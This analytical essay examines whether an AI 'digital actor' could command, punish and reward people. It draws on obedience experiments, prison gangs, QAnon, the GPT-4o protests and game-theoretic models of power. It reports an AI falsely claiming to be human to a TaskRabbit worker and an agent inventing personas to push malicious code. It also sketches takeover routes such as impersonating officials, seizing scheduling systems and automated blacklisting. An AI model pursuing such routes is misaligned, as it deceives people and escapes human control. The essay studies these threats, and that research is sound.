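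The gang also enforces deals and settles disputes, which is useful to dealers because they cannot sue a buyer who cheats them or ask the police to protect their corner. As Skarbek explains, the gang has a reason to provide these services because it takes a share of what the dealers earn. Like Aumann's mediator, it gives people a service they want, but unlike the mediator, it can punish those who would rather not pay.

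Communication helps the gang, but it does not seem to be the source of its power. In *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Skarbek said that gang leaders used to struggle to keep track of a huge number of people in different prisons, and that smuggled mobile phones were solving this problem. Prison directors told him they could not stop the phones. But the gang was taxing street dealers long before phones were common in prisons, and a phone would be of little use to a leader whom nobody in the jails obeyed.

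California's gangs also gained that obedience in person. The state's prisons had no gangs for about a century. As the prison population grew in the 1950s and 1960s, inmates could no longer know everyone's reputation, violence increased, and the first gangs formed for protection. People who could fight built the gangs, and their successors now run them from locked cells. To gain the same hold over its supporters, a digital actor would need some equivalent of the county jail, a place where they expect to end up and where other people would act on its orders.

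### Orders from nobody in particular

The anonymous poster behind QAnon began with no office and no power to jail anyone. In October 2017, someone on the American message board 4chan claimed to be a government insider with a high security clearance and predicted that Hillary Clinton was about to be arrested. Clinton was not arrested, but the poster, whom readers called Q, wrote almost 5,000 messages over the next three years. The messages claimed that President Trump was fighting a secret war against a ring of child abusers who controlled much of American public life. A large movement grew up around these messages.

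Readers recognised Q's posts by a code that the message board generated from a secret password. The code could not show who Q was, or even whether Q was always the same person. Q later moved to 8chan, another board, whose operators in effect became Q's custodians. In 2022, two teams that had compared writing styles concluded that Ron Watkins, who had helped run 8chan, probably wrote many of the later posts. He denied it.

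Q also relied on the authority of the president and the army, claiming that both were on the followers' side and would soon make mass arrests. Followers therefore thought they were supporting the people who controlled armed force. An anonymous poster who claimed to be working alone would probably have attracted less interest.

QAnon is good evidence that an anonymous figure can change what many people believe, but much weaker evidence that such a figure can command them. Q mostly told followers to study clues, spread the word and trust the plan, which took little except time. In June 2020, Q asked for slightly more by calling on followers to take an oath. Many posted videos of themselves doing so, including Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser. Posting a video could embarrass them in front of neighbours or employers, but it did not require them to risk prison.

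Some followers did take such risks. In 2018, one blocked a bridge near the Hoover Dam with an armoured truck, and in 2019 another killed a New York Mafia boss. Many joined the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. But Q had not told the first two to act, and had posted nothing for about four weeks before the Capitol attack. Trump had called people to Washington under his own name. Nobody seems to have counted how often followers carried out instructions from Q that required risk or sacrifice, but clear examples are hard to find.

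Followers who choose their own targets and dates can do great damage, but they are less useful to someone who wants to govern. A newcomer to power needs several officers to act together, and an officer who attacks a minister on his own initiative may only alert the rest of the government.

A hidden source can also win trust by being right. Between 2014 and 2016, up to three million people followed Fuat Avni, an anonymous Twitter account that often announced police raids in Turkey before they happened. An AI with good information could build a reputation the same way, and more honestly than Q did. But Fuat Avni's readers only had to believe the warnings, which is very different from obeying orders.

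### Using, keeping and gaining obedience

Hitler, de Gaulle and Erdoğan each held their country's highest office before the crisis, so they needed mainly to show that they were alive and still claimed that authority. If people already accepted a digital actor as their ruler, it might keep their obedience through messages about as well for a while. Distance may still weaken an order, as it did in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone.

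How long an absent ruler keeps authority seems to depend on what the people around him want. Mansour wanted the Taliban to think Omar was still in charge, so Omar's name carried authority even after he died, whereas Salazar lost power while still alive because Portugal's president wanted a working prime minister. In both cases, the people who controlled access to the ruler decided what everyone else believed about him. An AI could be in either man's position, in which case it would not be governing.

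Gaining authority at a distance is much harder than keeping it, as de Gaulle found in 1940. That June, as a little-known general in London, he used the radio to ask French soldiers to go on fighting Germany with him. Most of the French troops in Britain chose to go home, and by the end of July he had only about 7,000 volunteers. When he used the radio to stop a mutiny in 1961, he had already led an army and two governments. In 1940 he had also needed British money and bases to get started, which suggests that an AI's best chance might be a powerful sponsor who already commands people.

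These cases are not a fair sample. People remember Remer's telephone call and the rule of the Mexican Mafia because they are surprising, while orders that soldiers quietly ignored seldom make good stories. In March 1917, Tsar Nicholas II telegraphed from his military headquarters, hundreds of kilometres away, that the disorders in his capital must stop by the next day. When that day came, troops shot dozens of demonstrators. The following morning, soldiers from one of the regiments that had fired mutinied and killed their commander, and by evening much of the garrison had joined them. Nicholas abdicated three days later. Everyone knew that his order was genuine and that he was the lawful ruler, and he still had millions of men under arms elsewhere.

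## Whether people take orders from machines

A digital actor would need people to obey it even though it is distant and a machine. Psychologists have tested how much each of these two factors weakens obedience, by having the experimenter give instructions over the telephone and by replacing the experimenter with a robot. Outside the laboratory, AI systems have been asking people for money and work since 2025.

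### Orders by telephone

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran his obedience experiments in 1961 and 1962. He told volunteers that they were helping with a study of learning. Each volunteer had to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, adding 15 volts each time up to a maximum of 450. The other man was an actor who received no shocks, but the volunteer heard him complain, scream, demand to be released and finally fall silent. If the volunteer hesitated, an experimenter in the room told him to go on. In the first experiment, 25 of 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts.

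Milgram pointed out in *The Perils of Obedience* that the experimenter did not threaten punishment and could not offer incentives, so he had only his authority. A digital actor that has not yet started paying people is in about the same position.

In another version, the experimenter explained the task, left the room and gave the rest of his orders by telephone. Most accounts put full obedience at about 21 percent, compared with 65 percent when he stayed. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry checked Milgram's original data sheets for *Meta-Milgram* (2014) and counted 9 of 40 volunteers, or 22.5 percent. Some of the others falsely told the experimenter they were raising the voltage. If a volunteer refused, the experimenter could often change his mind by coming back into the room.

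When the experimenter left recorded instructions behind, 15 of 40 volunteers obeyed to the end. The difference between these 15 and the 9 who obeyed in the other version could easily be chance in groups this small. Across both versions, 30 percent of volunteers obeyed an absent experimenter, less than half the usual rate. Haslam and colleagues also combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 volunteers. After they allowed for other differences between the versions, the experimenter's absence cut the odds of full obedience by about two-thirds.

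Milgram thought that volunteers went on partly because it felt rude to defy the experimenter to his face. When the experimenter left the room, they no longer had to do that, but he also could no longer see what they were doing. The experiment does not separate these two effects. A digital actor would have more trouble with the first, because it could read the shock machine's records and catch anyone who lied, but it could not stand beside volunteers and make them feel awkward.

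Later researchers have found serious problems with Milgram's work. Recordings show that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed reluctant volunteers harder than the published procedure allowed. Gina Perry, who studied the archive, concluded that only about half of the volunteers fully believed the shocks were real, and that two-thirds of that half disobeyed. The 65 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would really hurt a stranger on command. The comparison with the telephone version is more reliable because volunteers in both versions could have had the same doubts, though the experimenter would also have found it harder to press people by telephone.

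In some settings, people readily obey a voice on the telephone. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling published an experiment in which a stranger telephoned nurses at work, said he was a doctor and told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug, twice the maximum on the label. Hospital rules forbade nurses to act on such a call, but 21 of the 22 were about to give the drug when an observer stopped them. When other researchers repeated the test in the 1970s with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues first, only 2 of 18 complied.

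The caller in Hofling's experiment had no authority of his own, but the nurses obeyed him because their hospital had trained them to obey doctors and he sounded like one. A digital actor might get the same obedience by presenting itself as part of an organisation that people already work for, at least until somebody checked.

### Robots in charge

In the 2013 study *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues had volunteers rename hundreds of computer files by hand. According to Discover, the supervisor was either a 27-year-old man or a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, and both were called Jim. When volunteers wanted to stop, Jim urged them to continue. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reported that 86 percent obeyed the man and 46 percent obeyed the robot. Those who obeyed the robot renamed files for 80 minutes, though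 some argued with it before going back to work.

Nearly half of the volunteers obeyed, which is a lot given that the machine was the size of a toddler and could do nothing to anyone who left. But obeying meant only a dull afternoon, and some of them may have just wanted to finish what they had agreed to do.

Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, ran a series of similar experiments in which about half of the volunteers kept going when a robot told them to. They found no sign that obedience depended on the robot's body or on whether people thought it was acting on its own. They suggested that its perceived status as an authority might matter more. This suggests that an AI might not need a body to be obeyed, although a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

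Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gap on another tedious task, with 63 percent obeying a humanoid robot and 75 percent a human. But people under the robot worked more slowly and less well. This would matter to a government because a tax collector who stays in his job but does little can be as much of a problem as one who resigns.

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) describes a study that put a robot in the role of Milgram's experimenter. According to Science in Poland, such studies now have to stop at the tenth button, or 150 volts, for ethical reasons. About 90 percent of the volunteers pressed all ten buttons, whether a robot or a professor gave the orders.

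The test was probably too easy to show whether people obey a robot as readily as a human, as this result suggests. In an earlier Polish experiment with a human in charge, described by the British Psychological Society, 90 percent had also gone as far as the rules allowed. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, a later study of the same kind, reported 90 and 77.5 percent in two groups of 40. When nearly everyone obeys a human, a robot can hardly do better, and a modest disadvantage might not show up. The modern version stops at about the point where obeying becomes difficult, since the victim in Milgram's original procedure first demanded to be released at 150 volts.

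People may follow a machine even more readily when they are frightened and short of time. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", pointed away from the door people had come in through and towards another exit. All 26 participants followed it, although half had just watched it lose its way. In further tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come.

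Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under the pressure of the emergency. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot that had made mistakes. But the people in the smoke were also trying to save themselves, and they presumably thought that a building's safety robot would know the way out. Following it was therefore more like taking the advice of Aumann's mediator, which people follow out of self-interest, than like paying a tax.

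A ruler needs many people to obey at the same time, which magnifies differences in obedience of the size that Milgram and Cormier found. Suppose the ruler needs six of the ten officers to obey, and each officer decides independently and is as likely to obey as a participant in the laboratory.

| Who gives the orders | Share who obey | Chance that at least six of ten obey |
|---|---|---|
| Milgram's experimenter, in the room | 65% | 75% |
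| Milgram's experimenter, by telephone | 22.5% | 1% |
| The man called Jim | 86% | 99% |
| The robot called Jim | 46% | 28% |

The robot gets about half as much obedience from each person as the man does, but its government would fail about seven times in ten and his hardly ever. Real officers would not decide independently, because they watch one another. When Milgram tested this effect with two actors posing as fellow volunteers, only 4 of 40 real volunteers went to the end after the actors refused to continue. When the actors urged the volunteer to go on, 29 of 40 went to the end, barely more than without the actors. An AI whose orders are already weaker than a man's would therefore lose more from a visible refusal than it would gain from visible enthusiasm.

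### The people behind the robot

In all of these experiments, university researchers had recruited the volunteers, chosen the task and put the robot in charge. Cormier and colleagues noticed that some people shifted the authority from the robot to a person. They may have obeyed the robot as they would a sign in a car park, presuming that someone responsible had put it there.

Some of Milgram's lesser-known versions suggest how much such backing matters. In one, the experimenter was called away and left another volunteer, really an actor, to choose the shocks. Of 20 people, 11 obeyed this stranger to the end, which is about the same proportion as obeyed the experimenter himself, given the small numbers. In another version, the experimenter gave the actor no authority and the actor only suggested raising the voltage. This time 4 of 20 went to the end. Haslam and colleagues caution that the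 second group also received less definite orders, which may explain much of the difference. Still, the first group shows that people will obey someone with no standing of his own if a recognised authority has appointed him. They might obey a robot appointed in the same way.

The prestige of the institution seems to matter less. Milgram moved one version of the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, under the name of an unknown research company. Obedience was 47.5 percent there, and the difference from Yale could have been chance. But the volunteers still dealt with a human experimenter from what looked like a real company.

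A more helpful test would have a machine give orders on its own behalf and tell people that no person or organisation stands behind it. Nobody seems to have published such a test with orders that require much sacrifice to carry out. The robot experiments so far show that people will accept a machine as an institution's representative, but leave open whether they would accept it as the institution itself.

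An institution can also withdraw its backing. Milgram reported that when two of his experimenters gave opposite orders, nobody gave a shock beyond the point where the experimenters disagreed. By Haslam and colleagues' count, only 4 of 20 volunteers reached 450 volts in a second part of that test. If a company announced that its AI was malfunctioning and told people to ignore it, the AI's followers would be in a similar position. Some might side with the AI, but many would probably stop and wait.

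### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Outside the laboratory, a person may obey an AI knowing what it is, obey one they mistake for a human, or obey a company that uses AI to manage its staff. Much of the evidence that people follow machines comes from the last two situations, where people think they are obeying other people. The protests over GPT-4o, however, involved people who knew it was an AI, and many of them loved it.

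OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first protests. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Many also objected that the change was forced on them, which Lai considers a large part of how private grief became a collective protest. However, the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are hardly typical of ChatGPT's users.

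The movement lasted much longer than the first removal. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts between August 2025 and March 2026. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that it had made newer models warmer and easier to customise, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Many of the others could not have chosen GPT-4o because they had no paid account.

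According to PiunikaWeb (2026), users planned demonstrations outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and in other cities on several days before the deadline. Reliable attendance figures are hard to find. On 10 February, the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) announced a formal campaign by what it called a global coalition of users and developers. OpenAI retired the model three days later anyway.

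These people acted on behalf of an AI, which is different from taking orders from it. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o planned the protests or chose their dates. In 2025, some users published texts that their chatbots had written, including prompts meant to recreate a favourite personality in another model, but copying a text into a forum takes very little effort. The protesters had GPT-4o in common. They would have waited for its signal if it had been their hub, but other people organised them.

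The protests show that an AI can make itself harder to remove without giving any orders. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally attentive can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety problem. OpenAI gave in to the protests in August, when it had taken GPT-4o from everyone at once, but not in February, when most users had moved to something else. Whoever controls an AI can apparently outlast this kind of support by first giving people a substitute they like.

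### Turning up and giving money

AI systems have also asked people for things directly. One of the clearest cases comes from AI Village, an experiment in which the public watches several AI models pursue a goal, each using its own computer and all sharing a chat room. In June 2025, the models wrote an interactive story and invited people to hear it in Dolores Park in San Francisco. Twenty-three people came, and a human volunteer hosted the event because the models could not be there in person.

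The guests knew that AIs had invited them, which was probably the main attraction. Spending a free evening in a park and getting a good story out of it is also among the easiest things to ask of people. A tenth such event, after the novelty had worn off, would be better evidence of how well an AI's invitation draws people.

Earlier that year, the models in AI Village had raised about $2,000 for charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) tested fundraising far more carefully. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than the winners of an online persuasion tournament and debaters from the world championships, even though the humans could research their subjects, practise for hours and win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional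 canvassers from a British fundraising company at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

This is the strongest evidence in the section that an AI's writing can persuade people to give something up. It also counts against Shulman's view that people resist persuasion a good deal, at least when the request is small and the cause is popular. The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster than any human could. Expert humans who received coaching did as well as an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

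But donors gave their money to Save the Children, a century-old charity that they had good reason to trust. They did not have to trust the AI with it or believe that anyone else would give. An AI would find it harder to raise the same money for its own use, and asking for a tenth of people's income every year would be an entirely different kind of request. The conversations were also all in writing, so these canvassers could not smile and wait for an answer, as a canvasser at the door can.

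It is also unclear how long such persuasion lasts. A donor only has to stay persuaded until they donate, but a government's supporters have to stay persuaded through bad years and after hearing from the other side, whose AI would have had the same training in supplying information.

### Working for an AI

Paying people makes it much easier to get them to do things. In early 2023, evaluators testing GPT-4 for OpenAI wanted to see whether it could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out software. With some help from the testers, it asked a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve one. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

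GPT-4 evidently treated being an AI as something to hide, but many workers have since accepted jobs from an AI that was open about it. In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and people from Andon Labs, an AI testing company, refilled the shelves at its request for an hourly fee. Claude lost some of the starting money Anthropic had provided, partly because customers talked it into giving discounts, so people in that shop had at least as much influence over the AI as it had over them.

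RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical errands. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, offered his services there for two days and found that many of the jobs were publicity for AI companies. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic, but the errand turned out to be an advertisement for a start-up, and he did not do it. Thousands of people had signed up to work for AIs, but the site had little work for them.

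None of these employers had its own money; a laboratory, a company or an agent's owner supplied it and could stop. Like any paid courier, the workers had little reason to care who employed them. Their jobs show that a digital actor with money could hire people to carry things and fill shelves, but provide almost no evidence about whether those workers would stay if a rival paid more.

Far more people take daily instructions from software that belongs to their employer. Ride-hailing drivers go where an app sends them. In 2019, *The Verge* published a letter from an Amazon lawyer showing that the company's software measured warehouse workers' output and could generate warnings and dismissals without a supervisor, although supervisors could overrule it. Wu cites workplace research that calls such systems a new "contested terrain of control", because workers resist how managers try to use them.

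A driver who follows his company's app is obeying the company, which pays him and can end his contract. If the company replaced the software, he would follow the new software instead. The millions of people who take orders from software at work therefore show that people will accept instructions directly from a machine, but not that the machine has any authority of its own. Their acceptance removes one possible obstacle to rule by a digital actor. It also suggests one way an AI could gain power. If it took control of a company's scheduling system, it would have a workforce already used to obeying that system, and would keep it until the company noticed.

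### Breaking rules and taking risks

Few people have broken a rule or taken a serious risk because an AI told them to, and in the best-documented case of an AI trying this, the people it asked refused. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026 that it had given AI agents the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions the institute counted.

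In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source program. It invented people online to pressure the program's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused.

Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* identified the person who had raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to put on his résumé. He noticed hidden malware in a proposed change to a program called myNetwork and posted a warning. The agent replied from two accounts, arguing in detail that he was wrong. Demir did not back down. He assumed he was arguing with a human because it was lying to him, and only later learned that it was an AI.

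The agent invented people to agree with it, whereas a human conspirator would have had to recruit them, and it could presumably have invented many more. But the invented people had no reputation, and Demir could read the code himself. He and the maintainer also lost nothing by refusing, while accepting could have harmed everyone who used the program. An officer who thinks his colleagues will arrest him if he refuses, and who can't check whether the colleagues writing to him exist, is in a very different position.

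Imitating somebody who already has authority may work better than inventing a new person. The fraudsters who robbed Arup did this in a video meeting with faked colleagues, and Hofling's caller did it using only a title. An AI could do the same, and might get people to move money or open doors when they would never have done so for a machine. But the authority would belong to the person being imitated, and the AI would lose it when that person found out. It could not build a lasting government by imitating ministers who might disown its orders the next day.

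Some people have taken great risks with an AI's encouragement. On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend, which encouraged him when he described his plan. A court sentenced him to nine years in 2023. He knew he was talking to an AI, but the plan was his own, and he was seriously ill at the time. Like the QAnon followers who acted alone, he was dangerous but would have been of little use to anyone who wanted to govern.

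There is therefore little evidence that people will obey an AI when obeying requires a serious sacrifice or risk. People have attended an AI's event, given money to a charity it recommended and done small jobs for a fee. There seems to be no clear case of several people jointly breaking a rule or risking prison on the orders of something they knew to be an AI, with no company, university or other human authority behind it. A ruler needs people to do such things fairly often, and a new ruler needs this from the first day.

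This gap is weak evidence that people would refuse to take risks for an AI, because hardly any AI has yet seriously tried to get a group of people to do so. AI agents that can pursue a goal for days have existed only since about 2025, and companies train them not to manipulate people and shut them down when they do. Diella, Albania's virtual minister, had a title but no powers, so her case doesn't fill the gap. Failed attempts would also be easy to miss, since people who ignore a strange message asking them to break the law seldom tell anyone.

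## Whether a ruler without guards can punish and reward

People who would not take a risk out of respect for an AI might still take it if the punishment for refusing or the reward for obeying were large enough. A ruler with guards and a treasury can jail people who disobey him and pay people who help him. Punishing is harder for an AI, which has no physical force and would have to get other people to do it. The AI would also have to convince its supporters that it would still pay them once it no longer needed them, though its lack of force might make that promise easier to believe.

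### Punishment by a third person

Basu (1986), in *One Kind of Power*, showed how one person can punish another without touching him, using the example of a landlord, a labourer and a merchant. Suppose the labourer gains 6 a year from buying at the merchant's shop, and the merchant makes 2 a year from the labourer and 5 from the landlord. The landlord wants the labourer to work for him on very bad terms. He announces that he will stop buying from the merchant if the labourer refuses and the merchant still serves him. The merchant would rather lose 2 than 5, so he would comply. The labourer knows this, so he accepts any demand that leaves him worse off by less than 6 a year.

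If the landlord's only threat were his own refusal to deal with the labourer, the labourer would reject any offer that left him worse off than not dealing with the landlord at all. Economists had usually treated that as the limit of what a landlord could extort. Everyone in the example does what is best for him in the circumstances, but Basu compared the labourer to a man who gives a mugger his watch to save his life, since neither can go back to the position he was in before the meeting.

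The threat works only because the landlord is the better customer. If he made the same demand of three labourers and all three refused, together they would be worth 6 to the merchant, who would do better to keep them and lose the landlord. A digital actor that wanted a shop, bank or employer to punish people would have to be worth more to that organisation than those people were.

Governments use this method on a large scale. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and threatened to sanction foreign companies that did business there. The European Union extended a law that forbade its companies to comply with the American sanctions. The French oil company Total still gave up its gas project in Iran. It had pointed out that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing. Total had little to fear from American soldiers, but American courts could have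 seized its property in the United States. The American financial system is also harder to replace than almost any other business partner.

### Shunning

The landlord has 5 of his own to take away, but the king in another of Basu's models has nothing of his own and still takes a share of every trader's goods. People consider a trader disloyal if he refuses to pay or if he trades with somebody disloyal. Suppose a trader loses 3 by paying and would lose 10 if nobody traded with him. If he expects the others to stay loyal, he pays. If one of them refuses to pay, he stops trading with that person, because otherwise the rest would stop trading with him. The king only has to show his displeasure with those who disobey. Even without a king, people could keep wasting part of their goods in a ritual that they all dislike.

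Basu took this idea from Akerlof's *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976), which uses it to explain why people follow caste rules. When someone breaks the rules, people who had no part in the matter stop dealing with him, because otherwise they would become outcasts themselves.

A case from Ireland shows how powerful shunning can be. In September 1880, the politician Charles Stewart Parnell told a crowd to shun anyone who took over the farm of an evicted tenant. That autumn, people in County Mayo shunned Charles Boycott, a land agent who had tried to evict tenants. His labourers left and shops refused to serve him. The government sent about a thousand soldiers and policemen to protect fifty volunteers who harvested his crops, and the operation cost far more than the crops were worth. Boycott left Ireland in December.

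Parnell had no guards, and the British army was on the other side. But Boycott's neighbours knew one another and already hated the landlords, and some of them threatened violence against people who hesitated. Parnell's speech probably gave them a focal point for shunning Boycott, which many of them were ready to do, and he could hardly have made them shun a popular doctor.

Shunning also works only on people who need one another. Basu imagined a kingdom with two provinces that want different goods and so never trade with each other. Everyone in the inner province pays the king, and everyone in the outer province refuses. The inner traders look like the king's cronies, though they may care less about his favour than the outer ones do. A digital actor might similarly control programmers who all depend on a few shared websites, but have no control over farmers who sell at the local market.

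### Why the first punisher would obey

If the labourer refuses and the merchant serves him anyway, the landlord has to stop buying from the village's only shop to carry out his threat. Doing so hurts the landlord too, and it comes too late to change what the labourer did. A merchant who expects the landlord to back down will ignore the threat. Basu acknowledged this difficulty, which the economist Amartya Sen had raised about threats in general, but kept the threat in his model because people do make such threats.

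Hatlebakk (2011), in *Triadic power relations in rural Nepal*, found that the threat becomes credible if there are several merchants. An example with two merchants suggests why. Suppose the landlord buys only from merchants who turn the labourer away, if there are any, and otherwise buys equally from both. The labourer also buys equally from both if both serve him. The table shows what one merchant earns.

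| | Other merchant serves the labourer | Other merchant turns him away |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the labourer | 3.5 | 2 |
| Turns him away | 5 | 2.5 |

Each merchant does better by turning the labourer away, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if they both served him. The landlord loses nothing by moving his business from one shop to the other, so he has no reason to back down. Hatlebakk also found support for the model in household data from Nepal, where the landlords' influence through merchants depended on how many landlords there were. A digital actor would probably have more success with ten competing suppliers than with a single supplier it could not replace.

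The king's traders have a different problem. Each would punish a refuser only because he expects the other traders to punish him if he doesn't, and they would punish him only because they expect the same treatment. Basu showed that a trader who believed this would shun the first refuser, but noted that a complete proof would have to follow the reasoning through every later step. Everyone in the model pays, so nobody has to punish anyone, and the traders never find out whether the others would.

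An established ruler can rely on this untested belief for a long time. A digital actor would begin without that belief, so it would first have to do as the landlord does and take away something of its own that the punisher values. Money would help it more than eloquence. There seems to be no published experiment in which an AI asked people to punish someone for disobeying it, so we don't know how many would.

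### Laws as announcements

States depend on the same kind of expectations. In *Laws and Authority*, Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016) pointed out that passing a law does not change what anybody is physically able to do. A judge could jail people without a law, and a jailer could release them despite one. They therefore regard a law as *cheap talk*, a message that does not itself change anyone's payoffs and works only by changing what people expect of one another. For many years Connecticut had a ban on contraceptives that almost everyone ignored. During the Second World War, American courts let the government imprison Japanese Americans as though the constitution allowed it.

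They define authority as the ability to make something happen by saying it, given how the others respond. A frail Mafia boss has authority over a gunman who expects the other gangsters to kill him if he disobeys. Someone whose friends always eat where he suggests has authority over where the group eats, but he may not be able to send each friend to a different restaurant. When people care mostly about doing the same thing, anyone could have this authority, so the theory gives no reason to expect them to choose an AI over a king or a parliament.

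Better information could be such a reason. In an example from the paper, prudent drivers obey a speed limit only if they expect at least half of all drivers to obey it, because each speeder is more likely to be caught when fewer people speed. Reckless drivers always speed. Either two-thirds or one-third of drivers are prudent, and nobody knows which. The probability that two-thirds are prudent is 25 percent, but a driver who notices that he is prudent raises it to 40 percent. If all the prudent drivers obeyed, he would expect 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1/3, or about 47 percent, of drivers to obey. This is just below half, so he and all the other drivers speed.

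Suppose a court knows the true share of prudent drivers and announces a speed limit only when that share is two-thirds. Prudent drivers infer from the announcement that enough others will obey, so they slow down even though the court has added no police. An AI that talked to millions of people might know better than anyone which orders enough of them would follow, and could build authority by giving only those orders.

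A court that cared a great deal about safety would also be tempted to announce the limit when only a third of drivers were prudent. If drivers came to expect this, they would learn nothing from the announcement and would all speed again. The example also assumes that the police do their job, which a digital actor could not assume.

Mailath and colleagues also modelled how authority might grow from a record of good advice. Three people with the same aim repeatedly choose between two actions. They follow the majority until a lone dissenter is right, and then follow the dissenter until he is wrong and the other two are right. If one of the three is an AI that is right 90 percent of the time and the two people are each right 60 percent of the time, the group ends up following the AI about 77 percent of the time and the majority 19 percent. But all three share an aim and find out afterwards who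 was right, while in politics people often disagree about both.

### What a digital actor could withhold

A digital actor could punish people only by taking away things they wanted, and other people could often give those things back.

| What it could withhold | When this would hurt | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | The supporter has no other employer as good | A rival who pays him instead |
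| Access to accounts or software | He can't do his work without them | Custodians of the system |
| Information | He needs it at once | A colleague or another AI |
| A good reputation | Others rely on the AI's ratings | Courts, and people who know him |

Damaging someone's reputation comes closest to what Basu's landlord does, because it makes other people refuse to deal with that person. An AI could keep records on far more people than a village landlord could, and warn every shop and employer within seconds. But the warnings would work only if the shops and employers believed them. If the AI blacklisted someone by mistake or out of spite, people who knew him might stop trusting its warnings.

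A digital actor might also make its threats more believable by automating them. It could run a payment system that dropped any shop that served a blacklisted customer, so that nobody had to decide at the time whether the punishment was worth carrying out. But the people who maintain the system could still change the program, and shopkeepers with complaints would soon learn to go to them.

Banks and courts could interfere with this arrangement. If a bank froze the AI's accounts, the AI could no longer pay supporters or threaten to take its business elsewhere. The government can in turn fine the bank or revoke its licence. To keep the bank's cooperation against the government's wishes, the AI would have to be worth more to the bank than that licence, which is hardly possible in a country with a working government.

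Withholding things also can't stop someone who is willing to bear the loss. A guard can lock up a rebel who has savings and doesn't care about his reputation. A digital actor could make the same rebel poorer and less popular, but he could still walk to the building that houses its computers and cut the power.

### Promises backed by the threat of removal

A ruler who relies on rewards must convince people that he will pay. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, studied why this is difficult for someone seeking power. A leader needs his supporters most while he is fighting for the throne. Once he has it, he is tempted to keep the money he promised, and supporters who expect this will not fight for him.

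In a numerical example from the paper, an island brings its ruler 90 a year. A challenger comes about once every five years, and the ruler then needs his captains to fight. He and the challenger have 30 captains each, so their chances are even. Each captain will fight for a promise of 2.5 a year, which leaves the ruler with 15 a year. At the model's discount rate of 5 percent, keeping his promises is worth 100 to him. Breaking them and keeping all 90 a year until the next challenger comes is worth 360, even though nobody will then defend him. The captains can work this out, so they never join him.

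The captains can believe the ruler's promises if they meet regularly, learn when he has cheated one of them, and can remove him at once, because he then gains nothing by cheating. Myerson calls such a meeting of supporters a court, as in a royal court, and concludes that a leader can gain power by giving his supporters the means to depose him.

English history fits this argument fairly well. In 1672, Charles II stopped repaying many of the bankers who had lent him money. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament had much more control over the king, and the government's debt rose from about £1 million to almost £17 million in nine years. Parliament's control was not the only cause, because a war with France also made the government borrow far more. But lenders would hardly have supplied so much if they had expected another default.

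A digital actor could have an advantage here, because it has no guards to protect it from disappointed supporters. Its supporters could hold its signing keys jointly, so that any twenty of thirty could cut it off from its money. *Accessing the state*, a later paper on dictatorships, argues that institutions restrain a leader only when they give real power to the people around him. By that standard, control of the keys would reassure supporters much more than a seat on an advisory council.

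The AI's incentive to keep its promises depends on who can switch it off and why. Custodians who might shut it down whether or not it kept its promises would give it no reason to keep them, and would only lead supporters to demand more for their loyalty. Supporters need a way to shut it down if it cheats them and a reason to leave it running otherwise.

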